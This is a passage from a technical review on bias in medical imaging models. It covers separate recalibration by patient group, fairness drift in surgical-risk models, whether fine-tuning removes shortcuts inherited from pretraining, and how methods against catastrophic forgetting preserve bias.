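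A check of overall calibration would barely reveal the problem either. The average predicted risk is about 25% in A and 14% in B, or 19% overall, against a true rate of 20%. Applying the formula to the whole population would change nothing, because the overall prevalence is still 20%, as it was in the training set.

Any other shared intercept correction adds the same number to every patient's log-odds and leaves the groups 1.35 apart. A number large enough to give B a sensitivity of 0.84 would make the model flag 37% of the healthy patients in A. Separate corrections solve the problem by subtracting 0.54 in A and adding 0.81 in B, which gives both groups the starting point for 20% prevalence.

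| | Sensitivity in A | Sensitivity in B | False positive rate in A | False positive rate in B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First model | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Shared correction, chosen to help B | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Separate corrections | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The maker could get the same result by keeping the old scores and using a threshold of 0.30 for A and 0.10 for B.

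In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove that if the appearance of disease stays the same within each group, changes in prevalence do not affect sensitivity or the false positive rate at a fixed threshold. In their simulations, the gap in error rates between groups stayed at about 0.03 however far prevalence moved, while the difference in the share of each group flagged grew from almost nothing to more than 0.2. Under such a shift, a model therefore keeps whatever sensitivity gap it started with, whether zero or 17 points.

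### Evidence from chest X-rays

Kina and Petersen tested separate corrections on pneumothorax, grouping patients by whether they had a chest drain. In their training data, 75% of the X-rays with a pneumothorax showed a drain, compared with 25% of those without one. A network of the same type as CheXNet learned this association so thoroughly that it did worse than chance on the exceptions. Its AUC was 0.23 for distinguishing untreated patients with a pneumothorax from patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax, and 0.995 on the patients who fitted the pattern.

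The team then recalibrated the scores separately for patients with and without a drain, setting both groups to the same prevalence. The AUC became 0.73 for both the exceptions and the typical patients. Recalibration changed none of the network's weights, so the network must already have recognized signs of the disease itself. In this case, most of the harm came from the different baseline probabilities of disease that the model had learned for the two groups.

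The method also worked when the team trained only a small classifier on top of two large, frozen pretrained encoders. With one encoder, MedSigLIP, the AUC on the exceptions rose from 0.57 to 0.87, while the AUC on typical patients fell from 0.89 to 0.76. The correction may have gone too far, or an untreated pneumothorax may be easier to see. Each test set had only 100 images, and the drain labels for the Stanford X-rays came from another model, which was imperfect.

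Parikh and colleagues created a prevalence skew between the sexes by removing half of the Stanford X-rays of women with edema (fluid in the lungs), then trained and tested models on the remaining X-rays. The scores were well calibrated for both sexes, with calibration differing by only 0.01, but the error rates differed by 0.10. Some of that gap might have existed without the removal. The scores were right for the test patients because the test set had the same skew as the training set. In a hospital where women had edema at the original rate, the log-odds for women would be 0.69 too low according to the formula, because removing half the cases halves the prevalence odds.

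### Objections to separate corrections

Correcting each group separately requires the hospital to know a patient's group when it uses the model. Kina and Petersen's method, for example, requires knowing whether the patient has a drain. A patient's recorded race may be missing or wrong, and Asiaee and Aryan note that collecting such information raises privacy concerns. Lotter's separate thresholds for each X-ray view avoid this problem, but they can correct only the part of a gap between groups that comes from the view.

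The hospital also needs to know how common the disease really is in each group. Asiaee and Aryan estimated this from unlabeled data and found that two standard methods gave nearly identical results with at least 500 patients per group, but small groups at small hospitals will fall short. Missed diagnoses would also distort the figure. If doctors find only half of the disease in group B, its recorded prevalence will be 10%, and the first model will look perfectly calibrated. False labels can also harm a group when they are used to set the threshold. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), setting a mammography model's threshold with such labels cut its sensitivity for one group from 0.898 to 0.518.

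In the worked example, the first model already treats patients with the same image differently because of their group. It scores an image with no evidence either way at 0.30 in A and 0.10 in B, and the separate corrections remove this difference by bringing both scores to 0.20. Some people will object to any rule that treats such patients differently. That objection has more force when the true prevalence differs between the groups, because accurate risks then require different scores for the same image.

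Suppose the true rates were 30% in A and 10% in B. The first model's scores would then be correct, and the gap in sensitivity would come from applying one threshold to accurate risks. Setting both groups to 20% would still equalize sensitivity, but the model would report a 20% risk for some patients in A whose risk was 30%. Kina and Petersen nevertheless suggest that calibrating all groups to a common prevalence may be the better aim. Their suggestion is convincing for chest drains, which are not a sign of the disease, but less so for age, which changes the risk of many diseases.

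Another option is to prevent the model from recognizing the groups. This would work in the worked example, since a model that could not tell A from B would learn a prevalence of 20% for both. But if prevalence really differs, hiding the groups causes errors. Parikh and colleagues show that when a model must flag the same share of each group, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in prevalence. With true rates of 30% and 10%, that sum would be at least 20 percentage points. Group information is also difficult to remove. After the strongest treatment Parikh and colleagues tried on the edema models, sex was still recoverable with an AUC of about 0.6.

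Separate corrections can also make the model miss more cases in one group. In the worked example, missed cases fall from 55 to 32 in group B but rise from 20 to 32 in group A. Fewer patients go undiagnosed overall, and group A has fewer false alarms, but the model's maker would have to justify the extra missed cases in group A.

Finally, *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) reports that licenses for commercial models may forbid local recalibration. A hospital with such a license can only switch the model off or wait for the maker's next version.

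### Ten years of recalibration

In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) studied how repeated recalibration affected gaps between patient groups. The models predicted complications of surgery from information in medical records, such as a patient's other illnesses and the type of operation, rather than from images. The data covered 1,739,666 operations on about a million US veterans between 2013 and 2023.

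The team trained three models on cases from 2013 to predict death, unplanned hospital readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. Each was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The team left race out of the inputs and chose one threshold per model for all patients. They checked performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black with white patients and women with men.

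They kept one version of each model unchanged and updated another. A monitoring program compared predicted with observed risk across the whole population. When calibration worsened, the program selected a window of recent cases, and they used a statistical test to choose whether to keep the model as it was, correct the intercept, correct both the intercept and slope, or fit a more flexible curve. Over the ten years, the mortality model was recalibrated twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. The trees never changed, so all the patterns the models could detect in a patient's record still came from the 2013 data.

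From the start, the models' sensitivity was 14 percentage points lower in women than in men for readmission and 18 points lower for pneumonia, although the second figure is very uncertain because few women had pneumonia. False positive rates were also lower in women, by 11 and 9 points. The team found no difference between the sexes in AUC or calibration. This pattern matches the worked example, but here the difference in prevalence was real. Women had fewer complications, so a single threshold on well-calibrated risks would produce such gaps.

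Davis and colleagues use the term "fairness drift" for changes in such gaps over time. In the unchanged models, the difference in accuracy between women and men grew for all three outcomes. Recalibration had a different effect on each:

| Outcome | Sex gap in accuracy, unchanged model | Sex gap in accuracy, recalibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission | Widened | Stayed close to its original size |
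| Death | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia | Widened | Widened about as much |

The clearest change by race was in the pneumonia model, whose accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for white patients. Recalibration improved accuracy in both groups but did not close the resulting gap. Racial gaps in calibration were mostly stable, with or without updates.

Recalibration sometimes improved calibration but reduced sensitivity. The readmission model's sensitivity rose in the unchanged version but fell below its 2013 level after recalibration. Readmissions fell from 9.3% to 7.3% of cases over the decade, so recalibration probably lowered the model's scores while the decision threshold stayed the same.

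The study was exploratory and tested many trends without adjusting for how many it tested, so any single result could be due to chance. It also had no second set of models trained on different 2013 data, so it cannot show how much of any gap was inherited. It does show that recalibrating for the whole population can leave a gap between groups in place, narrow it or reopen it.

Recalibrating the pneumonia model, for example, brought back a difference in calibration between men and women. The model's calibration had worsened in men but held steady in women, which narrowed the difference, and recalibration then helped men more. Davis and colleagues think group size is the likely reason. Men had 91% of the operations, so a correction based on all patients mostly reflects how well the model fits men.

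## What fine-tuning keeps from the first model

Recalibration changes a model's scores but not the features used to compute them. Fine-tuning can change the features too, so it could remove a shortcut that recalibration would leave in place. Fine-tuning on data without the old skew does not always remove the shortcut, because training changes a weight only if the change reduces the error on the new images, and a shortcut that those images rarely trigger causes little error.

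### Why an old weight can survive

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, make the argument for a simple linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. For one training image, the gradient (the direction in which the error rises fastest) is:

gradient = (predicted value − true label) × image

Each training step therefore adds or subtracts a multiple of a training image from the weights. However long training lasts, the total change is a combination of the new images, so any part of the old weights at right angles to all of them does not change. When there are fewer images than pixels, some directions are always at right angles to every new image. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so fine-tuning on 1,000 images leaves the weights unchanged in at least 49,176 independent directions.

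Suppose the first model learned to add 0.8 to its score when an X-ray has a particular letter in the corner. At the new hospital, the letter has nothing to do with disease or with any other feature the model uses. Developers fine-tune the model for 500 steps with a step size of 0.1, minimizing half the mean squared error and refitting the intercept at each step. If a share *p* of the new patients have the letter on their X-rays, each step changes its weight as follows:

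new weight = old weight × (1 − 0.1 × p(1 − p))

The term p(1 − p) is the variance of the marker, which is largest when half the patients have it.

| Share of new X-rays with the letter | Multiplier per step | Weight after 500 steps |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1 | 0.80 |
| 2% | 0.99804 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.991 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.975 | Less than 0.00001 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.80 |

If 2% of the X-rays have the letter, the weight would need more than 2,200 steps to fall below 0.01. If none have it, the weight never falls. The weight also never falls if every X-ray has the letter, because the intercept offsets the extra 0.8 and the weight no longer causes any error. The shortcut would then do no harm at that hospital but would reappear at another one where only some X-rays had the letter.

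The weight falls towards zero only because the letter is unrelated to the new labels. If the letter still predicted disease at the new hospital, and a weight of 0.5 fitted the new data best, the weight would settle at 0.5 no matter how long training lasted.

A deep network is less predictable. Its features share weights, so training on images without the letter can still change the features that detect it. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step and would slowly weaken an unused shortcut. But images without the letter don't specifically train the network to stop using it.

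### Biases planted in the first training set

Salman and colleagues tested this on deep networks by adding a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet. They trained one network on the altered set and another on the original, then adapted both to new tasks, such as recognizing flowers or aircraft, using training images without the square. To measure the remaining bias, they added the square to test images that each network had classified correctly and counted how often its answer became wrong.

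When the team froze every layer but the last, the bias carried over to all the new tasks they tried. The last layer was new and started from random weights, so the bias must have come through the frozen features. When they let all the layers change, the bias still carried over, but less. In that setting, several other network designs were more resistant than their main one. Marking more of the original dog photographs with the square made the first model more sensitive to it, but did not consistently increase the bias after fine-tuning.

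The team then added the square to the new training images at random, so it no longer predicted anything. This removed the bias when all the layers could change, as the linear example would suggest, but did not fully remove it when the earlier layers were frozen.

Natural features were harder to remove. In one experiment, the team trained a network to tell dogs from cats using photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. In the first training set, people appeared with the dogs but never with the cats. Fine-tuning on 485 images of each animal, none of which included people, left the model highly sensitive to people, even when all the layers could change. This is like the first row of the table, where the new data contain no examples of the shortcut.

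Another experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, to train networks to classify faces as young or old. The skewed training set had 4,000 each of old men and young women, but only 1,000 each of young men and old women. The balanced set had 2,500 from each group. The researchers then fine-tuned both networks on another 10,000 faces, split evenly among the four groups. The network first trained on the skewed set still relied more on gender than the other, even when fine-tuning could change every layer. Because both networks were fine-tuned in the same way, the difference between them is bias inherited from the first training set.

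Biases that nobody planted can also persist. ImageNet has a class for chain-link fences, and networks trained on it associate a chain-like pattern with that class. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned such a network on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, none of them fences. When they laid the pattern over test images, the fine-tuned network's predictions shifted heavily towards particular classes. The predictions of a network trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch did not shift this way. Even a large update to the weights can therefore leave an old bias in place if the new images never trigger it.

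### Correcting the bias with new data

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They trained one network to tell men from women and three control networks to recognize hats, bangs or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all layers of each network on 1,024 CelebA faces to detect one of 11 other attributes, and compared false positive rates for women and men.

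For seven attributes, the network first trained on gender had no larger gap than the most biased control. For the other four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes), it did. Three things made inheritance more likely:

- Correlation: the attribute was much more common in one sex in the new data, so gender still helped to predict it.
- Salience: the attribute was harder for a network to learn than gender.
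- Sample size: there were few new images. The gap for earrings matched the control's after about 512 images, while the gap for eye bags took about 4,096.

The researchers next tried to reduce bias by changing the mix of the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned MoCo, a widely used pretrained network, on a task in which women made up 20% of the people with eye bags. The resulting model wrongly reported eye bags far more often in men than in women. They then raised women's share of the training faces with eye bags, while keeping the same test set and the same number of training images (1,024).

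| Women's share of training faces with eye bags | AUC | False positive rate in women minus rate in men |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 |

Collecting suitable new images is not always possible, so Wang and Russakovsky also tried giving more weight to the images they had. This helped less. Reweighting to the equivalent of 30% reduced the gap from −0.45 to −0.34, and reweighting to 40% reduced it to −0.17 while AUC fell from 0.892 to 0.86.

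The researchers found a similar pattern when the first training set had left out one form of an object. In one test, they fine-tuned networks on 128 images to recognize household objects from around the world. When 10% of those images came from a geographically diverse collection, a network first trained on ImageNet was right 8.4% of the time, compared with 13.1% for one first trained on more diverse photographs. Raising the share to 20% brought the ImageNet network to 21.7%, a larger gain than the more diverse first training set had provided.

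### Why the two studies differ

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that the studies' results differ because Salman and colleagues froze layers. This explanation fits the yellow-square results but not the CelebA experiment, in which gender bias survived full fine-tuning on balanced data. Sample size doesn't explain the CelebA result either, because that fine-tuning used 10,000 faces, more than twice the number at which the gap for eye bags disappeared.

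The choice of task probably matters more. Salman's network classified age in both rounds of training, so it began the second with gender already associated with the age label. Wang and Russakovsky's network had learned to recognize gender but had never been trained to link it to eye bags. Wang and Russakovsky also excluded age from their 11 attributes because it looks different in men and women, which may make age harder to separate from gender. An update to a medical model usually keeps the same disease label, so in this respect it is closer to Salman's experiment.

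The studies also had different aims. Salman and colleagues tested whether models with skewed and balanced starts differed at all after the same update. In the eye-bag experiment, Wang and Russakovsky looked for a mix of new data that would reduce the model's total gap. A suitable mix can do this even if some inherited bias remains, because a bias in the new data can offset it. The change in the gap from −0.46 to −0.27 therefore doesn't measure how much inherited bias they removed. Some of the original gap also came from the new data, in which men had most of the eye bags.

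The results are compatible. Fine-tuning is most likely to remove a shortcut when all the layers can change and the new data contain many cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Leaving the shortcut out of the new data is much less reliable.

### Pretrained models for chest X-rays

Developers of medical models increasingly start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained so that it can be adapted to many tasks. In *How Fair are Medical Imaging Foundation Models?*, Khan, Afzal and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned six of these models on Stanford chest X-rays. Three were pretrained on everyday photographs and three on medical images. They measured each model's average AUC over 14 labels and the AUC gap between the best and worst groups, using test sets with balanced demographics and equal prevalence.

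The models pretrained on medical images were more accurate overall but had larger gaps by sex and race. To find out whether the gaps came from pretraining, Khan and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group. This helped, and every pretrained model now had a smaller racial gap than a model trained from scratch. But in most cases, the models pretrained on medical images still had larger gaps than those pretrained on photographs. Khan and colleagues conclude that balanced fine-tuning removes only part of the bias from pretraining.

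That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment cannot show that demographic skew is the cause. X-rays and everyday photographs differ in many ways besides the people in them, and the team did not pretrain a matching model on demographically balanced X-rays. Balancing the new data also made the training set smaller, so the gaps before and after balancing are not directly comparable.

Khan and colleagues also compared training only the last layer with training the whole network, using two models pretrained on photographs. The gaps below are in hundredths of AUC.

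| Model and layers trained | AUC | Sex gap | Race gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MoCo-v3, last layer | 0.719 | 1.56 | 3.66 |
| MoCo-v3, all layers | 0.787 | 1.08 | 3.00 |
| MAE, last layer | 0.667 | 2.59 | 3.00 |
| MAE, all layers | 0.793 | 0.92 | 2.77 |

Full fine-tuning gave smaller gaps in every case. This is consistent with frozen features preserving bias, but the models also became much more accurate, which could itself have narrowed the gaps.

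Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, studied a proprietary model trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays, over 700,000 of them from India. Users send in an image and receive its features, but cannot see or change the model's weights.

The team compared these features with those of an ordinary network trained on Stanford X-rays. They tested for differences between the sexes and between racial groups along the three main directions in which the features varied, which mostly reflected disease. The foundation model showed significant differences in 10 of 12 comparisons, and the ordinary network in 4.

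They then trained three classifiers of increasing complexity on the frozen features and measured performance as sensitivity minus the false positive rate. Performance on "no finding" was 6.8% to 7.8% below each model's average in women, and performance on pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) was 10.7% to 11.6% below average in Black patients. The more complex classifiers did not eliminate these disparities. The ordinary network had smaller disparities and was more accurate overall.

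The ordinary network was trained on different data from the foundation model and, unlike the frozen foundation model, could adapt to the Stanford images, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two differences. Glocker and colleagues suggest that freezing may explain part of the gap, but they could not establish where the bias came from. They say that unfreezing the model would let fine-tuning change how it produces features, which could override its biases. But they think the model is unlikely to unlearn such biases during fine-tuning and may exploit shortcuts in the new data.

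A later study involving Glocker weakens one explanation of these results. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of classifier on the frozen features of Rad-DINO, another chest X-ray model. The most accurate kind encoded race most strongly, but its performance gaps were not consistently larger or smaller than those of the others. Features from the network's early layers encoded race most weakly but produced the largest gaps. How easily race can be recovered from a model's features is therefore a poor guide to how unfairly the model will perform.

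### Recent evidence from X-rays, eyes and breasts

A clear recent medical example of a persistent shortcut is a network's attention to writing on X-rays. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines an attention head, a component that helps determine which parts of an image the network uses, in a network pretrained on ImageNet. On 123 of 200 chest X-rays (61.5%), the head focused on annotations in a way the study classes as spurious.

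Training only the last two blocks of layers and the classifier reduced this by one image, to 61.0%. Training the whole network raised it to 62.5%, and 121 of the original 123 images remained affected. According to the study, annotations followed consistent conventions in the new data, so they still helped to predict the label. In the linear example, the marker likewise keeps some of its weight because it is still useful. The results describe one component's behavior, not the number of wrong diagnoses. The shortcut also came from a network first trained on photographs, not from skewed medical data.

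*Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025) compares several ways of adapting models trained on images paired with text, from training a new last layer to training the whole network. Fine-tuning improved overall accuracy, but disparities between patient groups persisted. This is consistent with Khan and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning alone is not a dependable remedy, though the persistent gaps could also come from the new data.

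Studies of eye images give more reason to suspect the new data. *Benchmarking Vision Encoders for Image Classification in Ophthalmology* found modest gaps by sex and age that were similar across all the pretrained networks tested. If the gaps came mainly from pretraining, they should have varied more between networks. The study suggests that they may instead reflect bias in the data used for fine-tuning or testing. Lotfinia and colleagues' chest X-ray results also support this explanation, since balancing the racial mix in an encoder's training data did not narrow the gap in false positive rate.

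*Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models* comes closer to a controlled test. Its researchers used the same procedure to train two models on 904,170 retinal photographs each, one with images from patients at a London eye hospital and the other with images from patients in a diabetes program in Shanghai. After adaptation, both performed competitively on data very different from their first training sets. The team found gaps between age groups but little effect of sex or ethnicity. Inheritance of bias may therefore depend on the trait, although the cohorts differed in more than demographics, including the country and health program that supplied the images.

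*Bias and Generalizability of Foundation Models across Datasets in Breast Mammography* (2025) reports that pooling mammography data from many sources improved overall performance but left large gaps for some age groups and for women with extreme breast density. Methods for adapting models to a new source reduced the gaps but often lowered accuracy. Training methods designed to improve fairness gave more stable results across groups.

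Together, the newer studies support the finding that gaps often persist after fine-tuning, but their results differ on how much of those gaps comes from the first model. To find out, researchers would need a comparison like the one Salman and colleagues made using images of faces.

### Diverse skin images

The strongest medical evidence that new data can overcome an old disparity comes from dermatology. For *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022), Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues assembled 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford clinics, each with a biopsy result. The set included 208 images of light skin and 207 of dark skin, matched as closely as possible for diagnosis, age, sex and date.

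The team fine-tuned two models that had learned mainly from white patients. DeepDerm had trained on a mixture of clinical photographs and magnified images, and the other model on HAM10000, a collection of magnified images. The team updated all the layers, using 60% of the new photographs for training, 20% for choosing the final weights and 20% for testing, and repeated this with 20 random splits.

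| First training data | AUC before, light skin | AUC before, dark skin | AUC after, light skin | AUC after, dark skin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepDerm's mixture | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The gap closed in both models with only about 390 training images. The HAM10000 model improved far more on dark skin than on light skin, so the result is hard to explain as general adaptation to Stanford's photographs. The team had also tried three training methods meant to make DeepDerm more robust using only its original data, but none reduced the gap, and AUC on dark skin stayed between 0.45 and 0.50. Those methods balanced image sources rather than skin tones, so they did not directly test whether rebalancing the original data by skin tone would help.

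It is less clear that the models needed examples of dark skin in particular. Common diseases accounted for 42 of the 49 malignant lesions on light skin but only 16 of the 48 on dark skin, so fine-tuning also gave the models examples of rare cancers, mostly on dark skin. Both models still did worse on dark skin when tested only on common diseases. The AUC was 0.64 on light skin and 0.55 on dark skin for DeepDerm, and 0.75 and 0.62 for the HAM10000 model, but these estimates are imprecise. Daneshjou and colleagues did not fine-tune a comparison model on light skin alone, which would have helped to separate the effect of skin tone from that of rare disease.

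The results also don't show that the models became equally safe for both groups. Before fine-tuning, DeepDerm's sensitivity at its original threshold was 69% on light skin and 23% on dark skin. The team reported only AUC after fine-tuning, so a gap in sensitivity could remain. Each test split also had only about ten malignant lesions on dark skin. Fine-tuning reportedly used a step size 500 times that of DeepDerm's original training, so it may have replaced much of the old model instead of making small corrections.

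Later studies disagree about how much skin tone matters. The meta-analysis *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* estimates that AUC is 0.07 lower on darker skin and attributes this largely to imbalanced training data. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) reexamines Daneshjou's images and finds only a small effect of skin tone. It also considers whether a change in the mix of diseases better explains why models fail in new clinics.

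There is some evidence that medical imaging models inherit bias from the mix of diseases in their first training data. In *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, a model's errors were associated with particular groups of skin conditions but not with patient demographics. Its accuracy on one new dataset rose from 71% to 79% when the researchers resampled the cases to match the mix of diseases in the original development data. Updating models like this one with more examples of rare conditions may help more than only balancing skin tones.

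### Choosing data for an update

Balanced data are a reasonable starting point for updating a model. The review *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) describes fine-tuning on balanced and curated datasets as an effective way to reduce bias. Khan's results suggest that this is too optimistic if "balanced" means only equal numbers of patients from each group, because a shortcut may still give the right answer too often for the model to unlearn it.

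To correct a pneumothorax model's reliance on chest drains through fine-tuning, developers would need X-rays of patients with a pneumothorax and no drain, and of patients with a drain and no pneumothorax. Adding ordinary cases would help less, because the drain still predicts the right answer in them. Removing every X-ray with a drain from the new data would be worse, because training would then do little to change how the model responds to drains.

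This approach works only for shortcuts that developers know about. A hospital that has not seen the first training set may not know which marks or traits the model uses. It may also have too few X-rays that are exceptions to the shortcut. If the hospital gives extra weight to ten such X-rays, the model may learn the peculiarities of those ten patients instead of the disease.

Changing the mix of cases can also worsen calibration. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 men and 1,000 women in its update data, and 80 of the 400 people with a disease are women. To weaken the link between sex and disease, the hospital changes the data so that 160 of the 400 are women. Prevalence in the training data rises from 8% to 16% in women and falls from 32% to 24% in men. If these new rates do not match those in the clinic, the updated model may overestimate risk in women and underestimate it in men. The hospital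 would then have to recalibrate the scores separately for each sex, which could bring back some of the gap in error rates that it had tried to remove.

Limited access to a model restricts how much developers can change it with new data. Daneshjou and colleagues could not fine-tune a third skin model because its makers offered it only through an online service. Users of Glocker's chest X-ray model could train a new classifier but not change the features. Even when developers have full access, the penalties and stored examples they use to prevent forgetting may also preserve the old bias.

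## How methods against forgetting affect bias

Methods against forgetting can make inherited bias harder to remove. Each one preserves the old model's weights, its scores, some of its training images or a section of the network. The standard methods do not distinguish signs of disease from shortcuts, so they can preserve both. They can also protect patients. If a hospital's new data include no children, for example, fine-tuning may make the model worse at reading children's scans, and a method against forgetting can limit the damage.

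Researchers call each dataset in the sequence a task. A stable method mostly preserves what the model learned from earlier tasks, while a plastic one mostly adapts the model to the new task. Developers can usually adjust this balance, for instance by changing the strength of a penalty or the number of stored images.

### Protecting the old weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) keeps the weights that mattered most for the old data close to their old values. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), which introduced the method, compares the penalty to a spring that anchors each weight. *Addressing catastrophic forgetting for medical domain expansion* (2021) uses it when fine-tuning a medical imaging model on a second dataset. Training minimizes:

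total error = error on new data + (λ/2) × Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ,old is its value before the update, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the weight's importance, which makes some springs stiffer than others. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) gives the usual formula:

Fᵢ = average over old images of (∂ log p(label | image) / ∂θᵢ)²

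A weight is therefore important if a small change to it would strongly affect the probability that the old model assigns to the correct label. If the old model used a shortcut, the weights that detect the shortcut will often be important by this measure.

In the linear example, the first model adds 0.8 to its score when an X-ray has a certain letter in the corner, and the letter has nothing to do with disease at the new hospital. If a share *p* of the new X-rays have the letter, a weight of *w* adds p(1 − p)w²/2 to the error on the new data. The penalty adds λF(w − 0.8)²/2. The sum is smallest when:

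w = 0.8 × λF / (λF + p(1 − p))

| Share of new X-rays with the letter | Final weight, no penalty | Final weight, λF = 0.05 | Final weight, λF = 0.25 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 0 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.13 | 0.40 |

Without a penalty, the weight eventually falls to zero in all three cases, but with one it stops at the value in the table no matter how long training lasts. X-rays on which the letter misleads the model still weaken the shortcut, but they can no longer remove it completely.

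EWC may also protect a small group less well. Importance is an average over the old images, so a weight that matters only for a group with 5% of those images gets one-nineteenth the importance of an equally useful weight that matters only for the other 95%. Later training can then change the small group's weight more freely. Developers often estimate importance from a sample of the old data. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) found 200 samples sufficient for a collection of small everyday photographs, but 200 medical images would include only about 10 from such a group.

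EWC remains in use in medical imaging. *SynSAM*, for example, applies it to a model that outlines the zones of the prostate.

### Copying the old model's scores

Learning without forgetting does not require old images. Developers run the new images through the old model and record its scores. During the update, they penalize the new model both for departing from those scores and for getting the new labels wrong. The new model therefore also learns from the old model's errors on the new patients.

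Suppose two patients in the new data have the disease, and the labels correctly record this. The old model gave the first patient, from group A, a score of 0.80 and the second, from group B, a score of 0.40. If the network can fit each patient separately and both penalties use cross-entropy, the best score is a weighted average of the label and the old score:

best score = (1 + λ × old score) / (1 + λ)

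With λ = 1, the scores become 0.90 and 0.70, so half of the original gap of 0.40 remains. With λ = 3, they become 0.85 and 0.55, and three-quarters of the gap remains. Training on the labels alone would push both scores towards 1.

Developers often use the method when the new data have labels only for new diseases. The new model then learns to reproduce the old scores, because there are no labels to correct them.

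Pseudo-labels are similar, but developers first apply a threshold to turn each of the old model's scores into a yes or no. With a threshold of 0.5, the patient from group B would get the pseudo-label "no disease", and the new model would learn from a false label. In the earlier example, where a model had learned different prevalences for two groups, its pseudo-labels would mark 10% of diseased patients in group A as healthy and 28% of those in group B.

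### Storing old images or freezing part of the network

Replay mixes stored images from earlier tasks into the new training data. If developers choose the stored images at random, the store will have roughly the same skew as the first training set. For example, if 5% of the old images came from group B and 10% of those showed the disease, a random store of 1,000 images would include about five images of group B patients with the disease.

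Stored images can also keep a shortcut useful. Suppose 75% of the old X-rays with a pneumothorax show a chest drain, compared with 25% of those without one, while at the new hospital the figure is 50% for both. If half of the training images are old and half are new, and half of each group show a pneumothorax, a drain appears in 62.5% of the training images with a pneumothorax and 37.5% of those without. The drain still predicts the label, so the model can still improve its predictions on the training images by using it. *Towards Unbiased Continual Learning* reports that models can pick up shortcuts from stored examples as well as from new data.

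Other methods give each task its own part of the network. After each task, PackNet removes the weights with the smallest magnitudes, freezes the rest and makes the removed weights available for the next task. The frozen subnetwork keeps both its accuracy on the old task and any performance gap between subgroups, because its predictions can no longer change. Later tasks can also use the frozen features, so a shortcut learned on an old task can affect predictions on new ones.

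### Bias planted in the first task

Lee, Jung and Moon tested whether methods against forgetting pass on bias, in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation* (2023) and, with more data, in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2024). Their main experiments used everyday photographs and celebrity faces, not medical images. They trained pairs of models on two tasks. The first task was heavily biased for one model and unbiased for the other. The second was unbiased for both, so any difference between the two models on it was inherited from the first.

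In one experiment, the team converted some photographs to grayscale. In the heavily biased version of the first task, 99% of the images in half the categories were in color, and 99% of those in the other half were in grayscale. To measure bias, the team took test images that a model had classified correctly, switched them between color and grayscale, and counted how often the model then misclassified them.

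After ordinary fine-tuning, this happened for 11.53% of images if the first task was biased and 10.72% if it was not, so the model inherited only 0.8 percentage points. The difference was larger with every method against forgetting, and it mostly grew as the team made the methods more stable. The models in each pair had similar accuracy on the second task, so the biased first task had not simply produced a weaker model.

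The face experiment is closer to a typical medical update because both tasks used the same label (young or old). Methods against forgetting again passed on more of the first task's gender bias than fine-tuning did, and in the 2023 version, fine-tuning passed on almost none. But Salman and colleagues found inherited gender bias after fine-tuning on faces from the same collection, so whether fine-tuning erases a bias seems to depend on the details of training.

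Lee and colleagues also tested longer sequences and other kinds of skew:

- Persistence: in a sequence of ten tasks, bias from the first was usually still measurable in the tenth, even though the nine later tasks were unbiased. The effect was largest with the most stable settings.
- Accumulation: in a sequence of five tasks, bias in the last one rose with the number of earlier tasks that had the same skew. Two different biases, one involving gender and the other smiling, could also build up in the same model.
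- Milder skew: the bias still carried over when the first task was much less skewed. It carried over more strongly when the second task had some of the same skew.

Bias could plausibly accumulate in medicine, where successive hospitals may all have few scans of patients over 80. Each update would then add to the model's weakness on these patients.

An update can also make a model more biased on its earlier task, as happened when the first task was unbiased and the second was biased. This effect was largest with fine-tuning and smallest with stable methods, the reverse of the pattern for inherited bias. A hospital may therefore need a more stable method if its new data is skewed, and a less stable one if its old model is. To choose well, its developers would have to know which dataset is more biased.

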